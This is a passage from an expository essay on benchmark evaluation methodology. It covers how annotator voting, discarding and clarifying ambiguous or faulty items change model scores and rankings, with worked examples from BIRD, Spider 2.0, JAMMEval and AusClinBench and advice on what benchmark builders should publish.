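Voting is useful when people disagree about whether a question has an answer. *TyDI QA-WANA* (Riley, Shakeri and colleagues, 2025) has about 28,000 questions in 10 language varieties of West Asia and North Africa, each paired with a Wikipedia article that may not contain the answer. For each development and test question, three annotators each marked the shortest passage that answers it or reported that the article has no answer.

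If at least two of the three annotators found no answer, "no answer" is the only correct response. Otherwise, the builders ignore any "no answer" votes and compare the model's response with the remaining annotation it matches best. The vote therefore decides only whether an answer exists, and when one does, the rule comes close to accepting any answer an annotator gave.

Under this rule, the answer to a Turkish question asking how many types of acid there are is "two", because two annotators marked "two" and the third found no answer. An Azerbaijani question asks when Ukraine adopted its first constitution. One annotator marked 28 June, which the article gives as Constitution Day, but the other two found no answer, so the vote removed the mistake.

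Without the vote, a model that often returns "no answer" could get credit because of annotators' mistakes. Suppose each of the three annotators independently overlooks an existing answer 20% of the time. At least one will overlook it on 49% of answerable questions, and "no answer" would count as correct on all of them if any single annotation could earn credit. At least two will overlook it on only 10%.

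Even with the vote, a model can score well by responding "no answer" every time. That was the correct response to about 77% of the Algerian Arabic test questions, judging from the scores Riley and colleagues report for questions with and without an answer. A program that always gave it would score about 77, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 46.9. Riley and colleagues recommend reporting the two groups of questions separately, which would expose such a program because it would score zero on the questions that have answers.

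A majority can also outvote the one annotator who searched properly. Finding a passage is usually better evidence than failing to find one, and often only one annotator notices that a question has a second meaning. Seo and colleagues avoided this problem by moving disputed items to a separate dataset, GrayFacts, instead of settling them by vote.

### What each rule costs

| Rule | What annotators have to supply | Do models have to answer again? |
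|---|---|---|
| Accept any answer | All correct answers | No |
| Require every answer | All correct answers | Yes, because the instructions have to ask for them |
| Let the model ask | Each unclear phrase, its readings, and the reference answers | Yes, in a conversation |
| Vote | Several independent annotations | No |

Accepting any answer is usually the best choice for a tie, especially when the builder wants to keep the original wording or rescore old responses. It takes little work when an exam authority or a database already supplies the alternatives. An incomplete list also matters less, since a missing answer lowers the scores of only the models that give it. When a question has several readings, clarifying it is usually better, because every model then has to answer the same question.

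Requiring every answer makes sense when users would want the whole list, or when the benchmark is meant to test whether models notice other readings. The list then has to be complete, because models lose points for giving a correct answer that it omits. AmbigQA's checkers changed the workers' annotations for 24% of the development questions. Even so, the workers listed only up to three recent seasons for questions like the one about *Family Guy*. Builders can reduce this work by generating questions from a database, as Ji and colleagues did, but this limits the questions to what the database covers. If builders can't produce a reliable list, clarifying or discarding the question is safer.

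A simulated user is worth the effort for a benchmark of assistants that will talk to people, but it's a lot of work just to keep a few bad items. ARCS took 2.5 hours of annotation per question, or about 250 hours for its 101 questions, and its annotators wrote 413 different queries to cover the combinations of readings. BIRD-Interact's approach probably takes less work per ambiguity, because the clear version of each question already exists, but the resulting ambiguities may be less like those real users produce.

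Voting triples the annotation work compared with a single annotator, which Riley and colleagues used for their training questions. The extra work is worthwhile when annotators make occasional mistakes about something definite, such as whether an article contains a date. If they disagree because they read the question differently, more votes will only show which reading is more popular, and the builder would do better to clarify the question.

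## How far do these choices move scores and rankings?

Rewriting faulty questions can give a model a different score than discarding them, and the choice can change which of two models ranks higher.

### One benchmark, three scores

Suppose a share *r* of a benchmark's items are defective. A model's accuracy is *u* on the sound items, *d* on the defective items with their original wording and answer keys, and *c* on the defective items after the builder clarifies them.

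| Treatment of the defective items | Model's score |
|---|---|
| Leave them alone | (1 − *r*)*u* + *rd* |
| Discard them | *u* |
| Clarify them | (1 − *r*)*u* + *rc* |

Suppose a share *r* of the items is defective, and a model's accuracy is *d* on those items, *c* on them once they are clarified, and *u* on the rest. Discarding the defective items changes the original score by *r*(*u* − *d*), and clarifying them changes it by *r*(*c* − *d*). Neither change can be larger than *r*, so if 5% of the items are defective, neither treatment can move a score by more than five percentage points.

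The two new scores differ by *r*(*c* − *u*). They agree only when the clarified items are exactly as hard for the model as the sound ones (*c* = *u*). There is no reason to expect this, especially if the ambiguous questions cluster in difficult subjects.

The next table compares two invented models on a benchmark where a fifth of the items are defective (*r* = 0.2).

| | Model X | Model Y | Leader |
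|---|---|---|---|
| Sound items (*u*) | 0.80 | 0.78 | X |
| Defective items, original (*d*) | 0.40 | 0.50 | Y |
| Defective items, clarified (*c*) | 0.60 | 0.75 | Y |
| **Original score** | 0.720 | 0.724 | Y |
| **Score after discarding** | 0.800 | 0.780 | X |
| **Score after clarifying** | 0.760 | 0.774 | Y |

Discarding and clarifying both raise X's and Y's scores, but X leads after discarding and Y leads after clarifying. X scores two points higher than Y on the sound items, and Y scores 15 points higher than X on the clarified ones. The sound items carry four times the weight of the clarified ones, so Y leads overall if its lead on the clarified items is more than four times X's lead on the sound ones, which here means more than eight points.

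Such reversals require a larger lead when few items are defective. With *r* = 0.05, the sound items carry 19 times the weight of the clarified ones, so Y would need to lead by more than 38 points on the clarified items to overcome the same two-point deficit.

### Estimates from real models

Su and Cardie (2026) give rough values for *u* and *d* in *Knowing but Not Showing*. They tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 AmbigQA questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. Average accuracy was 54% on the unambiguous questions and 46% on the ambiguous ones. When the models also received relevant Wikipedia passages, the figures were 67% and 55%.

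With the first pair of figures, discarding all the ambiguous questions would raise the average score from 49.4% to 54%. AmbigQA lists several answers for an ambiguous question, so the rise would probably be larger in a benchmark that lists only one. The models ranked in a fairly similar order on ambiguous and unambiguous questions. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were near the top on both, and the smallest Qwen model was at the bottom. If a model that leads on unambiguous questions usually leads on ambiguous ones too, reversals like the one between X and Y should be rare except between models with close scores.

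Some evidence suggests that clarified questions can be easier than sound questions left as written. In *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context* (2026), rewriting questions using background text raised accuracy by an average of 13 percentage points across several models and benchmarks. Giving models the background text with the original question didn't help, so the gain seems to come from the new wording. However, whoever rewrites a question may also do part of the reasoning needed to answer it.

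### Errors in two database benchmarks

Jin and colleagues found much larger changes in ranking than Su and Cardie's results suggest. They first measured how common errors are in two text-to-SQL benchmarks, BIRD Mini-Dev and Spider 2.0-Snow. BIRD Mini-Dev is a subset of BIRD's development set with 498 distinct questions. Spider 2.0-Snow is a harder successor to Spider, and they audited its 121 questions with public reference queries.

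An AI agent ran test queries on each item's database and reported any errors it found. Two of the four researchers independently checked every flagged item, and all four discussed the disagreements. They then searched for similar errors in other items and added errors from the Arcwise team's earlier audit of BIRD.

They found errors in 263 BIRD items (52.8%) and 76 Spider items (62.8%). An item can have more than one kind of error:

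| Error | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't follow the question's logic | 77 (29.3%) | 37 (48.7%) |
| The query misuses the data or the table structure | 152 (57.8%) | 44 (57.9%) |
| The item relies on wrong domain knowledge | 28 (10.6%) | 9 (11.8%) |
| The question is ambiguous | 78 (29.7%) | 18 (23.7%) |

The percentages are shares of the faulty items. About 16% of all the BIRD questions and 15% of all the Spider questions were ambiguous.

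Jin and colleagues count a question as ambiguous if reasonable readings lead to different results, or if it doesn't specify the output. One BIRD question asks for the "doctor's diagnosis", which could come from either of two tables. On seven of the 18 ambiguous Spider questions, a model gets no credit unless it deletes quotation marks from its results, a requirement that isn't in the questions. Hardly any model would guess this, so *d* is close to zero for all seven, and a fault like this lowers every score but can't change the ranking much.

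The Spider 2.0 team had already reworded 71 of the 121 questions for clarity in July 2025. According to Jin and colleagues, this reduced the error rate only from 66.1% to 62.8%, or four items, and introduced new errors in six items. One reworded question defines a percentage of motorcyclist deaths as deaths divided by collisions, which can exceed 100% if several people die in one collision. Clarifying a question does little to improve *c* if the reference query is still wrong.

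### Sixteen systems on corrected questions

To see how errors affect scores, Jin and colleagues used their random sample of 100 of the 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set. They ran 16 open-source systems from BIRD's leaderboard on the original and corrected versions of the sample. The 48 repairs changed the reference query in 41 items, the question in 19 and the accompanying hint in 17. The researchers also tested versions with only some of the corrections, including one with repaired reference queries but the original questions and hints.

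The table gives execution accuracy in percent, with rank in parentheses, for seven of the 16 systems. The last row gives the averages for all 16.

| System | Original | Only queries corrected | Everything corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 73 (1) | 69 (13) | 71 (7) |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71 (2) | 71 (7) | 69 (11) |
| GSR | 66 (4) | 75 (3) | 68 (13) |
| GenaSQL | 64 (6) | 75 (3) | 81 (1) |
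| CHESS | 62 (7) | 80 (1) | 81 (1) |
| MAC-SQL | 58 (14) | 70 (10) | 75 (5) |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 56 (15) | 58 (15) | 52 (16) |
| Average of all 16 | 62.4 | 70.4 | 70.5 |

After all the corrections, twelve systems improved and four got worse. Relative to the original scores, the changes ranged from −7% for SFT CodeS-15B to +31% for CHESS. Systems moved five places on average, with MAC-SQL rising nine and GSR and OpenSearch-SQL each falling nine. The rank correlation between the original and corrected versions was only 0.32. Rankings on the 100 original questions and on the full development set had a correlation of 0.85, so the sample represented the leaderboard fairly well before the corrections.

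Ambiguity explains less of the change in scores and rankings than it appears to from the headline figures. Correcting only the queries raised the average score by eight points, and the remaining corrections had almost no net effect. The query corrections also account for much of the change in rankings. The rank correlation between the first two columns is about 0.39, not much higher than the 0.32 for all the corrections together.

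CHESS went from wrong to right on 12 items where only the reference query changed. On 11 of them, its original answer already matched the corrected query, so it had been marked wrong only because the key was wrong. Those 11 items account for more than half of its 19-point rise.

Correcting the questions and hints did change individual systems' scores. GenaSQL gained six points between the second and third columns, and GSR lost seven. On items where both the text and the query changed, CHESS gained 14 and lost two, while SFT CodeS-15B gained three and lost ten. SFT CodeS-15B was fine-tuned for text-to-SQL and may have learned the annotators' habits, as T5+PICARD seems to have done with ties. On two other items, it made the annotators' mistake of not removing duplicates before counting.

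Another version gives a rough idea of how much clarification can raise scores. The AI agent rewrote the faulty reference queries as if the questions and hints had already been corrected, but the systems still saw the old text. The average score was 64.6%. It was 71.8% when the text was corrected too, with no rows added to the databases. The seven-point difference suggests that clearer text helps considerably when the reference query follows a reading that the original question doesn't make plain. This difference probably overestimates the effect of clarification, because nobody measured how many of the agent's queries were right, and some of the text corrections fixed wrong facts.

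The sample is also small. Eight of the 16 systems originally scored between 58% and 62%, so CHESS in seventh place and MAC-SQL in fourteenth were only four questions apart. On average, the corrections turned 16.4 of a system's wrong answers into right ones and 8.0 of its right answers into wrong ones. If a system gains *g* items and loses *l* out of *n*, the standard error of the change in its score is

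√(*g* + *l* − (*g* − *l*)²/*n*) / *n*.

The standard error for the average system is 4.9 percentage points, so a gain of 8.4 points is less than two standard errors from zero. CHESS's improvement is too large for the choice of questions to explain, but many of the smaller changes in score and rank could easily be different in another sample of 100 questions.

### Dropping the tasks an auditor flags

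Discarding flagged items avoids the work of correcting them, so researchers can try it on many more benchmarks. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 to audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent found major faults, which make a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of them. Another 15.1% had only minor faults, which someone with enough expertise could work around.

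The auditor sorted faults into three groups: instructions, the computing environment and evaluation. Instruction faults are the closest to ambiguity because they involve missing, ambiguous or misleading information. They made up 65% of the major faults in mathematics and 69% in science. Experts reviewed 56 of the major faults and fully confirmed 73% of them and at least partly confirmed 91%.

Wang and colleagues removed tasks flagged as faulty from five benchmarks and recalculated the published results. Average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests agents on command-line tasks. On DABstep, a data analysis benchmark, the average score rose by almost 13 percentage points. The next table covers the systems in the top 15 after each filter.

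| Benchmark | Faults removed | Gain in percentage points | Largest change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Major | 4.1 to 5.3 | 4 places |
| SWE-bench Verified | Major and minor | 10.7 to 13.2 | 8 places |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Major | 3.1 to 9.3 | 5 places |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Major and minor | 5.7 to 14.8 | 7 places |

Rankings change only when some systems gain more than others. On SWE-bench Verified, the top three stayed the same under both filters. Even the eight-place changes reflected small differences in score. One system fell from fifth to thirteenth, but after the filter only 0.8 points, or at most four of the benchmark's 500 tasks, separated fourth place from fifteenth.

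The larger gains come from also removing tasks with minor faults, which is harder to justify. If an expert could work out what a task requires, a strong agent might reasonably be expected to as well, and removing the task may just make the test easier.

There is also a risk of circularity, because for these results the auditor read records of agents' attempts and test results and could see which tasks they had failed. If that made it more likely to flag failed tasks, *d* would be low because of how the auditor chose the tasks, and scores would rise even if some of those tasks were sound. Wang and colleagues checked for this and found that agents had passed many of the flagged tasks, so the auditor was not simply flagging failures, but it may still have been more likely to flag them. The filter also removes tasks with environment and evaluation faults, so the gains can't be attributed to removing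 ambiguous tasks alone.

### Why rankings often hold

In several other projects, repairs raised scores a lot but hardly changed the order of the models. The most useful example for ambiguity is *JAMMEval* (Sugiura, Maeda and colleagues, 2026), which revised seven Japanese benchmarks of questions about pictures. Some had fewer than 100 questions, so the team preferred rewriting to deletion and kept 1,592 of the original 1,925 items. For example, the team rewrote an open-ended question that told the model to answer freely as a question about the opening date shown in the picture.

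They tested ten models on the original and revised versions, running each model three times:

| Benchmark | Average accuracy before | After | Best model's lead over the worst, before (points) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-OCR-JA | 22.4% | 65.8% | 26.0 | 0.78 |
| JA-VLM-Bench | 64.1% | 64.9% | 28.7 | 0.88 |
| Heron-Bench | 46.9% | 62.2% | 43.0 | 0.95 |
| CVQA-JA | 62.6% | 65.3% | 58.0 | 0.96 |
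| JA-Multi-Image-VQA | 66.5% | 71.1% | 61.2 | 0.99 |
| JDocQA | 42.5% | 68.8% | 35.3 | 0.77 |
| JGraphQA | 82.5% | 85.7% | 23.2 | 1.00 |

Heron-Bench offers the best evidence about ambiguity. On its original version, most of Gemini 3 Pro's recorded errors were mistakes by the judge model, mainly because the questions were ambiguous. After the revision, average accuracy rose by 15 points and the standard deviation between runs fell from 2.0 to 0.6 points, as expected if unclear questions had made the grading erratic. Sugiura and colleagues also removed 14.6% of the items and corrected answers that a language model had written, and these changes contributed to the results too. The 43-point rise on CC-OCR-JA mostly reflects a new format, in which models give short answers instead of transcribing all the text in a picture.

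Rankings tended to be more stable when the models' original scores were further apart. JGraphQA is the exception, but more than half of its items needed no changes. BIRD's ranking may have changed so much partly because its 16 systems originally spanned only 17 points, so corrections that helped some systems more than others could easily reorder them.

Rankings can stay the same even when most of the errors counted against models are spurious. When Ansari and colleagues excluded flawed questions and corrected the grading in physics benchmarks, scores rose by an average of 46 points across nine combinations of benchmark and model. On the physics questions in HLE, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% and Claude Fable 5 from 47.0% to 75.7%, so GPT-5.6 Sol stayed ahead. Grading errors were the main problem in two of the benchmarks, so these gains are weak evidence about the effect of ambiguity.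 In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, corrections to a sample of picture labels raised the best model's accuracy by 10.5 points, while Kendall's tau between the rankings before and after was 0.90. If there are no ties, 95% of the pairs of models stayed in the same order. Scores also rose with little change in order after the repairs to HLE and FrontierMath and after the Jais Team's removals.

Scores can be unreliable even when the ranking is stable. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) studied correct answers that automatic scoring rejects because of their wording. On ST-VQA, a benchmark about text in pictures, crediting these answers raised scores by 9.2 points on average, while the two closest models were only 1.4 points apart. The paper concludes that small gaps may mean little even if the overall order holds. The corrections ranged from 7.5 to 10.8 points across models.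 This range supports the conclusion better than the average does, because an equal correction for every model would leave the gaps unchanged.

### What builders should publish

A builder who repairs a benchmark should publish each model's score before and after the change, because readers may otherwise mistake the repair for progress in AI. In *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), the same GPT-4 model scored 49% on the original version of a benchmark of office tasks and 57% on the corrected one.

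The two scores should use the same responses wherever possible, because running everything again adds noise. If the builder rewords some questions, only those need new responses. In the BIRD experiment, CHESS gained 26 of the corrected items and lost four, a net gain of 22, but its score rose by only 19. It must therefore have had a net loss of three among the uncorrected items, perhaps because it answered some of them differently the second time.

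The margin of error should also account for the scores sharing the same items. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) warn against treating the original and altered versions as independent samples. For the average BIRD system, doing so would increase the standard error of the change from 4.9 to about 6.7 points.

Builders should report the effects of different repairs separately. They could first correct the wrong answer keys, then report one score with the ambiguous questions discarded and another with them clarified. Readers could then see whether the ranking depends on that choice, as it does for models X and Y. Jin and colleagues did part of this by releasing two versions of BIRD Mini-Dev, one with only the queries corrected and one with the ambiguities also resolved.

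Each decision also needs its own record. Li and colleagues propose eight fields for every fault found in an audit. An invented entry for the high jump question in a benchmark of 500 items might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and type | Item 212, tie |
| Date and method of discovery | 3 March, second annotator answered "Tamberi" |
| Results affected | All 12 models |
| Visible symptom | Models that answered "Tamberi" lost the point |
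| Origin | In the original benchmark, not from a repair |
| Fix and test | Accept either winner; confirm that "Tamberi" now earns the point |
| Score before and after | Model A, 71.0% to 71.2%; the other models listed separately |
| Status | Fixed |

The field for the fault's origin is useful because repairs can introduce new faults. While fixing one problem in their scoring program, Li and colleagues created another. The program compared the probabilities of two possible answers but looked only at the model's 50 most likely words, which often included neither, so it gave the same default answer for most items. The results looked plausible, and the team noticed the fault only when it inspected the probabilities.

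Version numbers tell readers which scores they can compare. Epstein (2026), in *AusClinBench*, tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian medical rules and published a history of every release. A score is comparable only with scores from the same version, or from a later version that only added models. Two of the releases show how to handle different repairs:

- In version 1.2, Epstein turned nine free-text questions into multiple-choice ones and ran every model on them again. Scores rose by 0.3 to 4.8 points, partly because the old scoring rejected correct paraphrases and perhaps partly because choosing from a list is easier.
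- In version 1.4.1, Epstein corrected an outdated answer about rheumatic fever and rescored the stored responses. The old key had marked 19 models wrong for giving the current rule and eight right for giving the old one. The correction moved every model by 0.7 points, some up and some down.

Rules for excluding items should not depend on which models take the test. Epstein treated a question as unclear if no model answered it correctly. When 15 new models were added, some of them correctly answered questions that the first ten had all missed. Those questions returned to the scored set and counted against the earlier models, whose scores moved by up to about 1.4 points, partly because of repairs to two other items. The rule now excludes nothing, but it shows that a hard question can be mistaken for an unclear one until a better model answers it.

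Reviewers who confirm faults without seeing how models scored should also choose the remedy without seeing the scores. Somebody who has seen the scores of X and Y can choose the winner by choosing the treatment. Pass marks should also be set before anyone sees the scores. Epstein raised the threshold for the leading model from 90% to 95% after seeing results, and disclosed the change. The leader scored 92.7%, with a margin of error that includes both thresholds, so whether it passes is undecided under either one. But if two of the answer keys it matched turned out to be wrong, it would clearly fall short of 95%.

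Benchmark builders often need model responses to find faults in questions. They can still keep finding faults separate from choosing remedies by showing a second person only the question, the answer key and the rival answer, and having that person choose the remedy under rules fixed in advance.
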